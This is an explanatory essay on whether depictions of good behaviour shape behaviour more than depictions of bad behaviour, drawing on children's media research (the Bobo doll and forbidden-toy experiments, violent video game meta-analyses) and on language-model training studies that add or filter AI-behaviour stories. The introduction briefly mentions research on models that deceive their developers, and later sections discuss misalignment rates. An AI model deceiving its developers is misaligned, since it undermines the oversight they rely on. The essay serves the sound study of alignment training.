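# Are depictions of good behaviour more formative than depictions of bad behaviour? Evidence from media research and language models

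## The question and what would count as an answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text, some of which describes artificial intelligence. Some passages show AI systems behaving badly, as in a film plot about a murderous ship's computer or a research paper on models that deceive their developers. Others show AI systems helping people and accepting correction. A developer who wants a well-behaved model can add text in which AI systems behave well or remove text in which they behave badly.

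Adding good depictions to a model's training text involves different work from removing bad ones. To add them, the developer has another language model write documents to a specification (synthetic documents) and mixes these into the training text. To remove bad depictions, which developers call filtering, someone has to find the unwanted passages in a huge collection, and a crude search also throws out harmless text that the model could have learned from. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trained models on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared adding and removing on otherwise similar models and reported a much larger improvement from adding.

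Broadcasters face an older form of this choice in children's television. They can make more programmes in which characters share and comfort each other, or fewer in which characters fight, and since the 1960s psychologists have measured how each kind affects children. The question in both fields is whether depictions of good behaviour are more formative than depictions of bad behaviour, meaning that they do more to shape what the viewer or the model does afterwards.

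A depiction here means a text, film or game that shows someone behaving in a certain way, such as a short story about a robot that refuses to deceive its owner. Instructions ("do not lie") and rewards are not depictions. Nor are demonstrations, which are training examples in which the model itself performs the behaviour in the assistant's role, such as a chat transcript in which the assistant refuses to deceive a user. Psychologists usually call good behaviour prosocial (it helps others or keeps to fair rules) and bad behaviour antisocial (it harms others or breaks such rules).

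### How a language model is trained

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and how people and characters tend to act.

Developers do this in stages. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI documented every stage of the models' training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, the main stage, on general text such as web pages and academic papers. Midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens that the team selected to strengthen mathematics, coding and question answering. The models then trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on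 their size, to learn to handle long documents.

Post-training turned the result into an assistant. The model imitated worked examples (supervised fine-tuning), then learned from pairs of better and worse answers (preference tuning), then from rewards for its own attempts (reinforcement learning). *Olmo 3* reports that the larger model took roughly 56 days on the computing cluster, with about 47 spent on pretraining, midtraining and the long-document stage, and about nine on post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the pretraining text.

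The stages of training have no fixed boundaries. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that midtraining has no standard definition. They use the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training that is shorter than pretraining, longer than post-training, and adds specialised text while keeping some general text. Tice and colleagues use "pretraining data" for all the unstructured text a model sees before post-training, including midtraining. A reader who learns that good depictions "in pretraining" changed a model should therefore check which part of the run the experimenters altered.

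Depictions mostly appear early in a language model's training, as text to predict. Later stages use demonstrations and rewards to train the assistant's conduct directly. A depiction can therefore change the base model (the model before post-training) but have little effect on the product people use.

### What media-effects research measures

Media-effects researchers study how films, television, games and other media change what people believe, feel and do. In a typical experiment, they randomly assign children to watch different things and then record how the children behave. Field experiments are similar but take place in a school or nursery over days or weeks. In a survey, researchers ask how much of a certain kind of content people watch and compare the answers with a measure of behaviour. Surveys cover ordinary viewing, where people choose what they watch, but kind children may prefer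 kind programmes, so a survey alone can't show whether the programmes made them kind.

To compare studies that count different things (tokens donated to charity, friendly acts per hour, minutes of patience), researchers convert each result to an effect size. The commonest is *d*, the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individuals scatter around their group's average:

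$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

Here M₁ and M₂ are the averages of the two groups and *s* is the standard deviation within them. If children who watched a film about sharing give away six tokens on average, the others give five, and the standard deviation is two, *d* is 0.5. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average child in the first group gives more than about 69 per cent of the children in the second. The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though a small shift in a serious behaviour can matter more than a large shift in a trivial one.

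Surveys more often yield *r*, a correlation between exposure and behaviour that ranges from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. For two groups of equal size, *r* equals *d* divided by the square root of *d*² + 4, so a *d* of 0.5 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.24. Anyone who compares an *r* from one review with a *d* from another without converting will think the first effect is about half its actual size.

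*Positive Effects of Television on Social Behavior* (Mares, 1996) is a meta-analysis that pooled 185 effect sizes from 39 sources on prosocial television. It is useful here because Mares recorded what the researchers had compared to obtain each effect.

### Comparisons that the question runs together

Suppose a researcher could produce four versions of the same child, or the same model. U has had its ordinary diet of depictions, G the same diet plus extra good ones, B the same plus extra bad ones, and R the ordinary diet with the bad ones taken out. The question of which depictions are more formative can then mean several things:

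- G against U: how much adding good depictions improves behaviour.
- B against U: how much adding bad depictions worsens it.
- R against U: how much removing bad depictions improves it.
- G against B: how far apart good and bad additions leave the two.
- G against R: which of the developer's two options works better.

The psychologist's question compares the gap between G and U with the gap between B and U, while the developer's compares it with the gap between R and U. An answer to one may not apply to the other. If the ordinary diet already contains many bad depictions, adding a few more may change nothing, while removing all of them changes a lot. Alternatively, removing them may achieve little because the remaining text conveys the same lesson less directly.

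Comparing G with B alone cannot settle either version. The difference between them is the sum of what the good depictions added and what the bad ones took away, and the two can't be separated without U. Many of the studies Mares collected had no control group and only compared children who saw prosocial content with children who saw antisocial content. She pooled those comparisons separately from the ones with a neutral or untreated group, and found values of 0.40 for the former and 0.28 for the latter. Subtracting one figure from the other would not give the harm of antisocial content, because different studies contributed to each.

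An untouched baseline also includes earlier exposure to both kinds of behaviour, because children in a control group have watched television at home for years. Mares cites a 1980 content analysis in which Greenberg and colleagues counted an average of 44.2 prosocial and 42.2 antisocial acts an hour in the favourite programmes of American fourth, sixth and eighth graders. One more film in a laboratory adds little to that exposure. An experimenter can show a child an extra film but cannot undo earlier viewing, so experiments of this kind can compare U, G and B but have no proper equivalent of R. With language models, a researcher can build all four but has to train each from the start.

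An experiment that removes bad documents also needs to control for the amount of data, because training on less data can have effects that look like those of removing bad content. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests a method for predicting, before a model trains on a dataset, whether the dataset will make it behave worse, and then uses the predictions to clean the data. One comparison group discards half the data at random. On 1,000 rows of ordinary chat data, random removal added more misbehaviour than any of the other three treatments, including no filtering, on three of the four models tested. In a separate automated audit of one model, GPT-4.1, the misbehaviour score rose by 0.21 after random removal, 0.13 with no filtering and 0.09 after targeted removal, although the error bars of the last two overlapped. Comparing targeted removal only with random removal would have made its benefit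 look more than twice as large as comparing it with no filtering.

### Four senses of "more formative"

Even with the comparison fixed, "more formative" has at least four senses, and the evidence for each looks different.

The simplest measure is the size of the immediate change in behaviour. A researcher shows a film, or trains a model, and measures behaviour straight away. In most laboratory studies of children's generosity, a child watches someone win tokens and donate some, then plays the same game and gets the chance to donate minutes later. Such studies produce clear measurements but provide the least evidence about character.

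Change per unit of exposure is more useful to a broadcaster or developer with a budget. A large effect from thirteen weeks of programmes may be smaller per minute than a modest effect from twelve minutes. In models the natural unit is the token, and adding documents can involve a very different number of tokens from filtering them out. The synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues added came to about one per cent of the training tokens, whereas their filter flagged about nine per cent of the pretraining data. Dividing each effect by the number of tokens would widen the advantage of adding documents, but it assumes that every token counts equally. The filter caught general discussion of AI as well as depictions of villains, and the synthetic documents described situations close to those in the main test. Returns also tend to diminish, so the first thousand stories may have more effect than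 the next thousand, in which case the average effect per token misstates the effect of adding another story.

A parent or a safety engineer cares more about spread, meaning whether the behaviour appears in situations that the depiction did not show. Mares found that effects on children were larger when the measured behaviour was the one the film had explicitly shown, with a correlation of 0.33 across 117 effects. In one study she describes, Friedrich and Stein showed children episodes of *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood* in which friends reassure a character who fears that a newcomer will replace her. They found no effect on whether the children then helped to repair another child's torn collage. The equivalent test for a language model uses questions about scenarios that no training document covered.

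The remaining sense is durability, and the findings in humans vary widely. Goldberg and Gorn found that *Sesame Street* inserts with multicultural themes increased children's interest in non-white playmates, but the effect had gone by the next day. *The effect of observation of model behavior on the establishment and stability* (1978) reports an experiment in which ninety boys either watched a film of children resisting attractive forbidden toys or watched no such film. Those who saw the film broke the rule less, both immediately and in a retest a week later. Johnston and Ettema studied children who watched *Freestyle*, a series against gender stereotypes, in class for thirteen weeks with related activities, and found that most of the effect remained nine months later. In a language model, later training rather than the passage of time can undo an early lesson, so durability means that the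 lesson survives post-training.

The same evidence can support opposite answers depending on which of these senses is used. In a meta-analysis of 230 early television studies, which Mares set out to update, Hearold concluded that prosocial effects were stronger and more enduring than antisocial ones, but also reported that antisocial behaviour was more likely to generalise from one context to another. On these findings, good depictions were more formative in the size and durability of their effects, but less formative in how far those effects generalised.

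### A worked example: the forbidden toy

In 1972 Wolf and Cheyne published an experiment that has all three groups needed for a comparison of additions. According to Mares, the researchers took boys aged seven and eight to a games room and let them play with the toys there, but forbade them one very attractive toy. Then they left each boy alone and secretly timed how long he took to touch it. Some boys had first seen a film of a boy who left the forbidden toy alone, some had seen one of a boy who played with it, and some had seen neither.

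Boys who had watched the obedient child typically held out for eight minutes, those who had seen no film for five, and those who had watched the rule-breaker for three. Both films shifted behaviour in the expected direction. Berger's *The Resistance to Temptation Paradigm with Modeling* reviewed experiments of this type and likewise found that conforming examples produced resistance and deviant examples produced deviance. The obedient film had the larger effect in minutes (three against two), but the rule-breaking film had a slightly larger effect as a ratio (1.67 against 1.6).

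| Scale | Obedient boy against no film | Rule-breaker against no film | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in minutes | 8 − 5 = +3 | 3 − 5 = −2 | Obedient boy |
| Ratio of times | 8/5 = 1.60 | 5/3 = 1.67 | Rule-breaker, slightly |
| Rate of giving in, per minute | 1/8 − 1/5 = −0.075 | 1/3 − 1/5 = +0.133 | Rule-breaker |

Every row uses the same measurements, but which example had the larger effect depends on the scale. In minutes, the good example changed the waiting time by 50% more than the bad one. As a ratio, the bad example had a slightly larger effect, since it divided the waiting time by 1.67 while the good one multiplied it by 1.60. If we treat temptation as a steady pressure, so that a boy who lasts eight minutes on average gives in at a rate of one-eighth per minute, the bad example had nearly twice the effect of the good one.

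Each of the scales is legitimate. Minutes are the right unit for someone who wants the toy left alone for as long as possible. But they favour the good example, because waiting time can rise without limit and can fall only from five minutes to zero. Ratios remove that imbalance, since a doubling and a halving count as equal changes.

Converting to *d* does not solve the problem. Mares gives no standard deviations for these groups, so nobody can compute *d* from her account, but two assumptions show how the order of the effects could depend on them. If every group had a standard deviation of four minutes, *d* would be 0.75 for the obedient boy and 0.50 for the rule-breaker, the same order as in minutes. If instead each group's standard deviation equalled its average waiting time, pooling over each pair of equal-sized groups would give about 0.45 and 0.49, and the rule-breaker would have the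 larger effect. Waiting times often vary in this second way.

Which example had the larger effect depends just as much on the baseline. If the two film groups stay at eight and three minutes, the effects are equal in minutes when boys who saw no film hold out for five and a half minutes. The effects are equal as ratios when those boys hold out for about four minutes and 54 seconds, only six seconds less than the reported five minutes. Mares gives the times in whole minutes, so rounding alone could reverse the ratio result, even before considering chance differences between small groups of boys. The experiment supports the claim that both examples mattered by broadly similar amounts, but it cannot show that one mattered more.

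It is also an unusually fair test, because the two films differed in little except what the boy did. In most comparisons, the good and bad depictions differ in other ways too. Mares cites Abelman's argument that television shows violence more vividly and explicitly than kindness, so comparing typical programmes partly means comparing exciting ones with quiet ones.

### Log-odds, a scale for comparing rates

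Experiments on language models usually measure behaviour in rates rather than minutes. The main one is the misalignment rate, the share of test cases in which a model picks or performs the action that its developers regard as harmful or disloyal. Rates can't fall below 0 or rise above 100 per cent, and both limits distort comparisons.

Whether good or bad depictions seem more formative can depend on how the change is measured. In an invented example, a model picks the harmful action in 20 per cent of cases. Adding good depictions to its training mixture lowers that rate to 5 per cent, while adding bad ones to the original mixture raises it to 45 per cent. The bad depictions had the larger effect in percentage points, 25 against 15, but the good ones could lower the rate by at most 20 points and achieved three-quarters of that. Ratios depend on which behaviour is counted. The harmful rate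 fell by a factor of 4 with good depictions and rose by a factor of 2.25 with bad ones, so the good depictions seem stronger. But the rate of harmless choices rose from 80 to 95 per cent with good depictions (a factor of 1.19) and fell to 55 per cent with bad ones (a factor of 1.45), so by that measure the bad depictions seem stronger.

Log-odds avoid both difficulties. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

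$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rate of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0, a rate of 20 per cent about −1.39, and a rate of 80 per cent about +1.39. The scale has no upper or lower limit, and counting harmless choices instead of harmful ones changes the sign of an effect but not its size. In the invented case, the good depictions shifted the model's log-odds by 1.56 and the bad ones by 1.19, so the good ones had the larger effect on this scale. Multiplying a difference in log-odds by about 0.55 gives a rough equivalent in *d*, here 0.86 and 0.65, which allows a cautious comparison with the human studies.

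The log-odds scale also suits language models. A model computes a score for every possible next token, and the difference between two tokens' scores is the log-odds of one against the other. When a test offers two lettered answers, the change in log-odds therefore measures almost directly how far training has shifted the model's preference between them.

Log-odds can mislead when rates are near zero. Suppose a model misbehaves in two of 1,000 test cases, and in only one after a change in training. Its log-odds of misbehaving have fallen by about 0.69, the same as if the rate had dropped from 50 per cent to 33. But the drop from 50 per cent to 33 involves about 167 cases, while the drop from two cases to one could be luck. Log-odds also measure influence on the model, not harm in the world. If a company's model handles a million risky requests a day, the larger drop would prevent about 167,000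 bad actions a day and the smaller one 1,000, so the difference in percentage points is the better measure of harm avoided.

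## How people learn from watching others behave well or badly

The boys in the forbidden-toy experiment changed their behaviour after one short film, although nobody had rewarded or punished them for copying it. Most learning theories of the mid-twentieth century could not easily explain this, because they held that people learn an action by performing it and experiencing the consequences. In 1941 Neal Miller and John Dollard applied that idea to imitation by rewarding children for going to the same box as another person, and the children learned to follow. Bandura (1971), in *Social Learning Theory*, objected that a light marking the correct box would have worked just as well, since the children had learned where to go but not how to do anything new.

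Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, proposed that people can learn an action in rough form before they ever perform it. He pointed to experiments in which people watched an unfamiliar performance, later described it accurately and often reproduced it without error at the first attempt. (Psychologists call the person whom others watch a "model", a usage that has nothing to do with language models.)

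### Four steps from watching to doing

Bandura's account has four parts: attention, retention, reproduction and motivation. Observers first have to notice the behaviour and pick out its important features. Their companions determine much of what they see, so members of a delinquent gang have more opportunities to learn aggression than members of a Quaker group. People also watch more closely when they find someone attractive or when that person's behaviour gets results.

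Observers then have to remember what they saw, as images or as words. Someone who watches another person walk a route can store it compactly in words, as a string of rights and lefts such as RLRRL, and will reproduce it more accurately than someone who relies on a mental picture. Mental rehearsal also helps, which matters when people have no chance to practise the behaviour or when others forbid it.

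Observers must also be able to carry out the behaviour. A child can learn how to drive a car by watching and still be too short to work the controls. Some kinds of good behaviour take more skill than hitting does. Mares notes that younger children are worse at recognising what other people feel and less sure how to help them, so a film about comforting a friend may show them something they cannot yet do.

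Finally, observers need a reason to act. They may notice a behaviour, remember it and be able to perform it, yet never do so because others disapprove. Incentives can also matter earlier, because people who expect a reward for copying someone tend to watch more closely and rehearse more.

These steps are the same for good and bad behaviour, so if one kind of depiction has more influence, it must have an advantage at one or more of them.

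### The Bobo doll experiment of 1961

In *Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models* (1961), Bandura, Ross and Ross tested whether children would copy an adult who was no longer present. They recruited 72 children aged three to five from Stanford's nursery school, put them in trios of children who were usually about equally aggressive, and randomly assigned one child from each trio to each of three groups.

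Children in two of the groups made pictures in one corner of a playroom while an adult sat in the opposite corner with a construction set, a mallet and a five-foot inflatable Bobo doll. For one group, the adult quietly assembled the construction set for ten minutes and ignored the doll. For the other, the adult began attacking the doll after about a minute. The adult sat on it and punched its nose, hit its head with the mallet, threw it in the air and kicked it around the room, saying things like "Sock him in the nose". The third group saw no adult. The researchers chose an unusual sequence of attacks because children punch such dolls anyway. A child who sat on the doll to punch its nose had probably learned this from the adult.

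An experimenter then let each child start playing with attractive toys and took them away, saying they were for other children. This mild frustration gave every child some reason to be aggressive. Each child next spent 20 minutes in a room with a smaller Bobo doll, a mallet, dart guns and quieter toys such as crayons and a tea set. Observers behind a one-way mirror scored the child's behaviour in each of 240 five-second intervals. The averages below give equal weight to boys and girls and to male and female adults.

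| Behaviour in the test room | After the aggressive adult | No adult | After the calm adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied physical attacks | 12.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Copied hostile remarks | 8.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Hitting other objects with the mallet | 20.0 | 13.3 | 6.6 |
| Other aggression that the adult had not shown | 20.7 | 15.4 | 14.3 |
| Punching the doll | 13.4 | 13.7 | 10.1 |
| Aggressive play with guns | 7.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |

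Children who had seen no adult scored only 1.6 for copied attacks. The bad example raised that score by about 11 points, while the calm adult lowered it by half a point. The bad example seems far more powerful on this measure, but the calm adult could not have lowered such a low score by much.

Mallet aggression towards other objects is a fairer measure, because scores could rise or fall. Watching an aggressive adult raised the score by 6.7 points and watching a calm adult lowered it by the same amount, but only the reduction was statistically significant. The reduction came mainly from the girls, who averaged 0.5 after watching a calm adult and 13.1 after watching nobody. Boys who had watched a calm woman scored higher than boys who had watched nobody, but only six boys had watched a calm woman.

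The calm adult was a limited example of good behaviour, because he or she helped nobody and did little that a child could recognisably copy. Children who had watched this adult spent more than twice as long sitting without touching any toys as those who had watched the attack, and Bandura and colleagues suggested that seeing inhibited behaviour restricts what children do in general. Their experiment therefore compared aggression with restraint. To compare aggression with generosity, the researchers would have needed a third adult who did something kind.

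### Learning a behaviour and performing it

In 1963 the same researchers published two further experiments. One, with 96 nursery-school children, compared an attack on the doll by a live adult with a film of the attack and a cartoon-style version with a cat. All three increased aggression, which suggested that the attacker did not have to be physically present. *A test of the "contiguity" and "generalized imitation" theories of social modeling* (Adams, 1971) reports that the live adult had the strongest effect, although other summaries describe the three increases as similar. In the second experiment, children who saw an aggressor rewarded behaved more aggressively than children who saw one punished.

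That difference could mean that children who saw the punishment learned less, or that they learned just as much but held back from copying the behaviour. Bandura tested these explanations in an experiment published in 1965. He showed 33 boys and 33 girls a film of an adult attacking a Bobo doll. In one version someone praised the attacker and gave him sweets, in another someone scolded and struck him, and in the third he was neither rewarded nor punished. Each child then spent ten minutes in a room with a doll.

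*Albert Bandura*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso, reports that children who had seen the attacker punished copied fewer of his acts than the other two groups did. When the experimenters then offered all the children stickers and juice for each act they could reproduce, those who had seen the punishment reproduced about as many as the others. They had learned the behaviour even though they had copied less of it before the reward was offered.

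Adams found a similar pattern using a different method. He rewarded half of 36 kindergarten children for copying an experimenter in a simple game with lights, and gave the other half no reward. All of them then watched a televised attack on a Bobo doll. The children he had rewarded were more aggressive when left to play for eight minutes. When he offered pictures and juice for reproducing the attack, he no longer found a significant difference between the groups. With 18 children in each group, he could have missed a modest difference.

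If children can learn a behaviour without performing it, they may have learned something from a film of bad behaviour even if a test finds no change in how they act. A viewer who sees a burglar caught may still remember how he opened the window. A child may also learn from a film how to comfort someone, but meet nobody who needs comforting during the test.

Bandura's second test, which rewarded children with juice for showing an adult what the man in the film did, measured what they remembered. The result establishes that the children who saw the punishment knew how to attack the doll, but not that they had become more inclined to attack anyone, as people sometimes infer. Most adults know many ways to hurt people and never use them, so a depiction can add to what viewers know how to do without changing how they are disposed to behave.

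### Does hitting a doll count as aggression?

Critics of these experiments often object that hitting a Bobo doll isn't aggression, which psychologists usually define as behaviour intended to harm another person. The doll feels nothing, cannot retaliate and bounces back upright after each blow. The 1961 figures give this objection some support, because children who had seen no adult punched the doll about as often as those who had seen the attack. Punching it therefore seems to be an ordinary way to play with it. The doll's novelty may also matter, since in a repeat of the experiment reported in 1990, children who had never come across a Bobo doll were up to five times as likely to imitate the attack as children who had.

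The narrator of Macmillan's *Bandura's Bobo Doll*, a film of one of the experiments, defends the use of a doll by comparing it to a test for bombardiers. He argues that an examiner would test how well they have learned their job with simulated targets, rather than ask them to bomb San Francisco or New York. This is a good defence of the doll as a measure of learning. But how a child treats the doll doesn't predict whether the child will hit a classmate, just as a bombardier's score on the practice range doesn't predict whether he will ever bomb San Francisco.

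The narrator also says that watching aggression made guns more attractive to children, even though the adult in the film had not used one. If so, the effect spread to behaviour the film did not show. The 1961 experiment found no such effect on gun play. It did find that aggression that did not copy the attack was more common among children who had seen the attack than among those who had seen the calm adult, but neither group differed significantly from children who had seen nobody.

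The experiments are therefore strong evidence that children learn specific acts by watching, but much weaker evidence that watching makes them more aggressive people. They measured behaviour within minutes of the children watching, so they cannot show how long any change lasted.

### One theory for good and bad content

Researchers who study repeated exposure to media often use the General Learning Model, which explains the effects of helpful and violent content through the same processes. Its central claim is that content changes a person's internal state, including thoughts, feelings and motives, which then shapes behaviour. *Aggressive motivation mediates the influence of prosocial video game play* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) summarises how the model distinguishes short-term from long-term effects.

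In the short term, content affects people through priming, arousal and imitation. Priming brings related ideas to mind, so a child who has just played a rescue game may think of helping more readily for a while. Over the long term, repeated exposure leads to observational learning of the kind Bandura described and changes emotional responses. For example, people who see a lot of violence gradually become less upset by it, which is called desensitisation. A single afternoon's exposure can therefore change behaviour through priming without having a lasting effect.

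Li and colleagues tested the short-term effect of video games on 132 Chinese children aged four to six whose teachers had identified them as relatively aggressive. Half played *Lemmings*, a game about leading small creatures to safety, for 15 minutes, and the others played *Tetris*, a puzzle game with falling blocks. Each child then set the loudness of noise blasts for an opponent who, unknown to the child, did not exist. On a scale from 0 (no noise) to 5, the *Lemmings* players chose 2.58 on average and the *Tetris* players 3.91, a *d* of about 1.0. The size of the difference is uncertain because the paper's averages for each age and sex imply overall averages of 2.09 and 3.80 instead.

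Part of the effect was associated with a weaker desire for revenge. This fits the theory, but the children reported that desire after setting the noise, so they may have been explaining choices they had already made. Players of *Lemmings* also carry out the rescues themselves and make progress when they succeed, so they learn from practice and reward as well as from watching.

No group played a violent game, so the experiment cannot show whether helpful content has more influence than violent content. The General Learning Model predicts that the two will affect behaviour in opposite directions, but not how strong each effect will be.

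### Why good depictions might have more effect

The main theoretical argument for good depictions comes from the psychologist J. Philippe Rushton, who pointed out in 1979 that helping agrees with existing social norms. Mares quotes his example of a stranger who, when asked for directions, replies that he knows the way but can't be bothered to explain. This would surprise most people, because they expect help. A child who copies a helpful character is doing what others already approve of. Mares cites Grusec's finding that people often respond to young children's spontaneous kindness with thanks, hugs or smiles. Mares concluded that good depictions should be at least as powerful as bad ones if they are alike in other respects, such as how attractive the characters are.

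In Bandura's terms, this argument is about motivation. The 1965 experiment supports its central assumption, because incentives made a large difference to whether children performed what they had learned. In everyday life, children are rewarded more often for sharing than for hitting.

The same norms could also limit what good depictions achieve. Children who already know they should share have little to learn from a film about sharing, whereas the attacks on the Bobo doll were new to almost all the children who saw them. But a depiction can remind people of a rule as well as teach it. The boys in Wolf and Cheyne's experiment all knew the toy was forbidden, and the obedient child's example still helped them resist it.

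People sometimes approve of bad behaviour. In Bandura and colleagues' 1961 experiment, several children admired a man who attacked a doll ("I want to sock like Al"), while some objected that a woman should not behave that way. Boys scored 25.8 for copied physical attacks after watching the man and 12.4 after watching the woman. Bandura and colleagues also describe earlier research on aggressive boys whose parents punished aggression towards themselves but encouraged it towards people outside the family. Some bad behaviour is rewarding even when nobody approves, since a child who grabs a toy gets the toy. A 1996 content analysis cited by Mares found that television programmes often presented violence as justified and showed little of its harmful consequences.

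Rushton's argument is therefore strongest where the people around the viewer reward kindness but not aggression. In a family or peer group that admires fighting, the same argument implies that the bad example would have more influence.

### Why bad depictions might have more effect

Abelman's point that television shows violence more vividly than kindness is about attention and memory, and research on how children follow stories strengthens it. Collins and colleagues found in 1978 that younger children tend to remember concrete acts from a television story but are less likely to remember the motives behind them. They can remember a punch without understanding the plot, but an apology makes little sense to them if they have forgotten the quarrel.

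Restraint is even harder to show, because a character who resists an impulse may not appear to do anything. Mares reports that Liebert and Poulos analysed programmes from 1974 and counted an average of eleven altruistic acts an hour, but less than one instance an hour of resisting temptation or controlling an aggressive impulse.

This disadvantage comes from how people make programmes, and a director can film a rescue as vividly as a fight. It should also matter less when viewers are already paying attention. Bandura describes an experiment in which children watched a screen intently in a darkened room. Those who expected a reward for accurate copying learned no more than those who did not. If vividness works like the expectation of a reward, it would make little difference in a laboratory and more at home, where children can look away or change the channel.

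The broadest argument that bad depictions are more formative comes from "Bad is stronger than good", a 2001 review by Roy Baumeister and colleagues. They collected evidence from many areas of psychology that bad events, feelings and feedback affect people more than good ones of similar size, and that people process bad information more thoroughly. On this view, one cruel act in a story could make a deeper impression than one kind act.

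However, most of that evidence concerns events that are bad for the person experiencing them, such as losing money or receiving harsh criticism. Watching someone else attack a doll is not bad for the viewer in that sense, and many children enjoy it. A strong impression also doesn't necessarily lead to imitation. For example, people may remember a cruel character for years because the character repelled them.

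The 1965 experiment suggests that the stronger influence of bad events can discourage bad behaviour. According to UTEP, children imitated the attacker less after seeing him punished, but seeing him rewarded produced about as much imitation as seeing no consequences. The punishment therefore influenced them more than the reward did. Adams reports instead that the children who saw the reward imitated most. If he is right, both consequences mattered, and the experiment gives less support to the idea that bad events have more influence than good ones.

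## Measured effects of violent and prosocial media

Theory gives reasons to expect either kind of depiction to have more influence, so the answer has to come from measurement. Psychologists have tested whether violent television, films and games make people more aggressive in hundreds of studies, and whether helpful characters make children kinder in a much smaller number. Few experiments compare both kinds of content with a neutral group.

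### Violent television and film

The standard figure for the effect of television violence comes from Haejung Paik and George Comstock, who in 1994 pooled 217 studies from 1957 to 1990. Their average *d* was 0.65, between medium and large on Cohen's rule of thumb. *La infancia construida* (Igartua Perosanz, 2008), which reviews the main meta-analyses, reports that the average was 0.74 in experiments and 0.38 in surveys. In experiments, participants watch concentrated violence just before they are tested, whereas surveys record everyday behaviour, which parents, friends and temperament also influence. Even the survey figure may overstate the effect, because aggressive children may prefer violent programmes.

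The binomial effect size display turns such figures into percentages. It treats half of all participants as aggressive, then adds half of *r* to 50 per cent for people who saw violence and subtracts it for those who did not. Igartua Perosanz gives an *r* of 0.37 for Paik and Comstock's experiments, so 68.5 per cent of those who saw violence would fall in the more aggressive half, against 31.5 per cent of the others. This gap of 37 points is a difference in how many people fall in that half, not in how aggressive they are, so Igartua Perosanz is mistaken in taking it to mean that viewers of violence behave 37 per cent more aggressively.

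Anderson, Berkowitz and colleagues (2003) wrote in *The Influence of Media Violence on Youth* that the debate over whether media violence increases aggression was "essentially over". They put the correlation between exposure to media violence and severe forms of violence at between 0.13 and 0.32. Their evidence includes experiments and longitudinal studies, which measure the same people at two or more times. Experiments can establish a cause, but for ethical reasons they rarely study anything more serious than mild aggression. Longitudinal studies can test whether children exposed to violent media are more violent as adults, but they cannot rule out every other cause. To connect the two, Anderson and colleagues cite research showing that people who are more aggressive in laboratory tasks also tend to be more aggressive outside the laboratory.

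That research supports using the laboratory tasks to identify aggressive people. It does not establish that a film that leads someone to choose a louder noise for an opponent today also makes that person more likely to start a fight next year.

Anderson and colleagues also argue that small effects can matter greatly. They describe a study in which psychologists at Yale guessed that differences in skill explain 25 per cent of the variation in whether a baseball batter gets a hit. The actual figure is about 0.3 per cent, but skill still decides championships because batters come to the plate so often. In the trial that established aspirin's value against heart attacks, the drug explained about 0.1 per cent of the variation, and the researchers stopped early because they thought it wrong to keep giving anyone a placebo.

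This argument applies to media violence only if the effects build up in each viewer or recur across a large population. *Short-term and long-term effects of violent media on aggression* (2006) is a meta-analysis covering television, films, games, music and comics. It found larger long-term effects in children than in adults, which fits the idea that children learn lasting habits from what they watch. Research on video games has since tested more directly whether the effects build up.

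### The dispute over violent video games

In *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (2010), Craig Anderson and colleagues meta-analysed experiments, surveys and longitudinal studies and concluded that violent games are a causal risk factor for aggression and for reduced empathy and helping. Christopher Ferguson reached a very different conclusion in *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?* (2015). He pooled 101 studies of children and adolescents and found correlations of 0.06 with increased aggression and 0.04 with reduced prosocial behaviour, which he called minimal.

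Prescott, Sargent and Hull, in *Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression* (2018), used only longitudinal studies. They collected 24, with more than 17,000 participants and gaps of three months to four years between measurements. Violent play predicted later physical aggression with a coefficient of about 0.11 after they allowed for how aggressive each person already was, and about 0.08 when they included every other control variable available. (These coefficients are on a scale roughly comparable with *r*.)

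Professional bodies also disagreed in public. Washington State Magazine's *The evidence that video game violence leads to real world aggression* quotes a 2015 resolution in which the American Psychological Association (APA) called the link between violent games and aggression one of the best established in the field. It also quotes a 2017 statement in which the APA's own media psychology division asked officials and journalists to stop linking violent games to serious aggression. Both could be right, since violent games might increase mild aggression, such as rudeness, without making players dangerous.

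In 2020 *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association’s 2015 Task Force* revisited the meta-analysis behind the resolution. The original was hard to reproduce, and it included some studies without relevant data and left out many others that were available. The new analysis found negligible relationships with aggressive or prosocial behaviour, small ones with aggressive thoughts and feelings, and stronger ones with desensitisation. Games may therefore change how players react to violence without much changing how they treat people.

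### Why the analyses disagree

The dispute is partly about control variables. Boys play more violent games than girls and also fight more, so a raw correlation between games and fighting partly reflects sex. Ferguson therefore used correlations that the original studies had adjusted for such factors. *The Limited Informativeness of Meta-Analyses of Media Effects* (2015), a commentary on his analysis, called this choice unjustified on methodological and theoretical grounds. Adjustment can hide a real effect. If violent games led a child to choose rougher friends, and those friends encouraged fighting, adjusting for friends would remove part of the games' effect.

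Control variables may affect results less than the debate about them suggests. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth...*, pooled 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found an overall correlation of 0.059. Studies with more of the relevant controls did not report significantly smaller effects.

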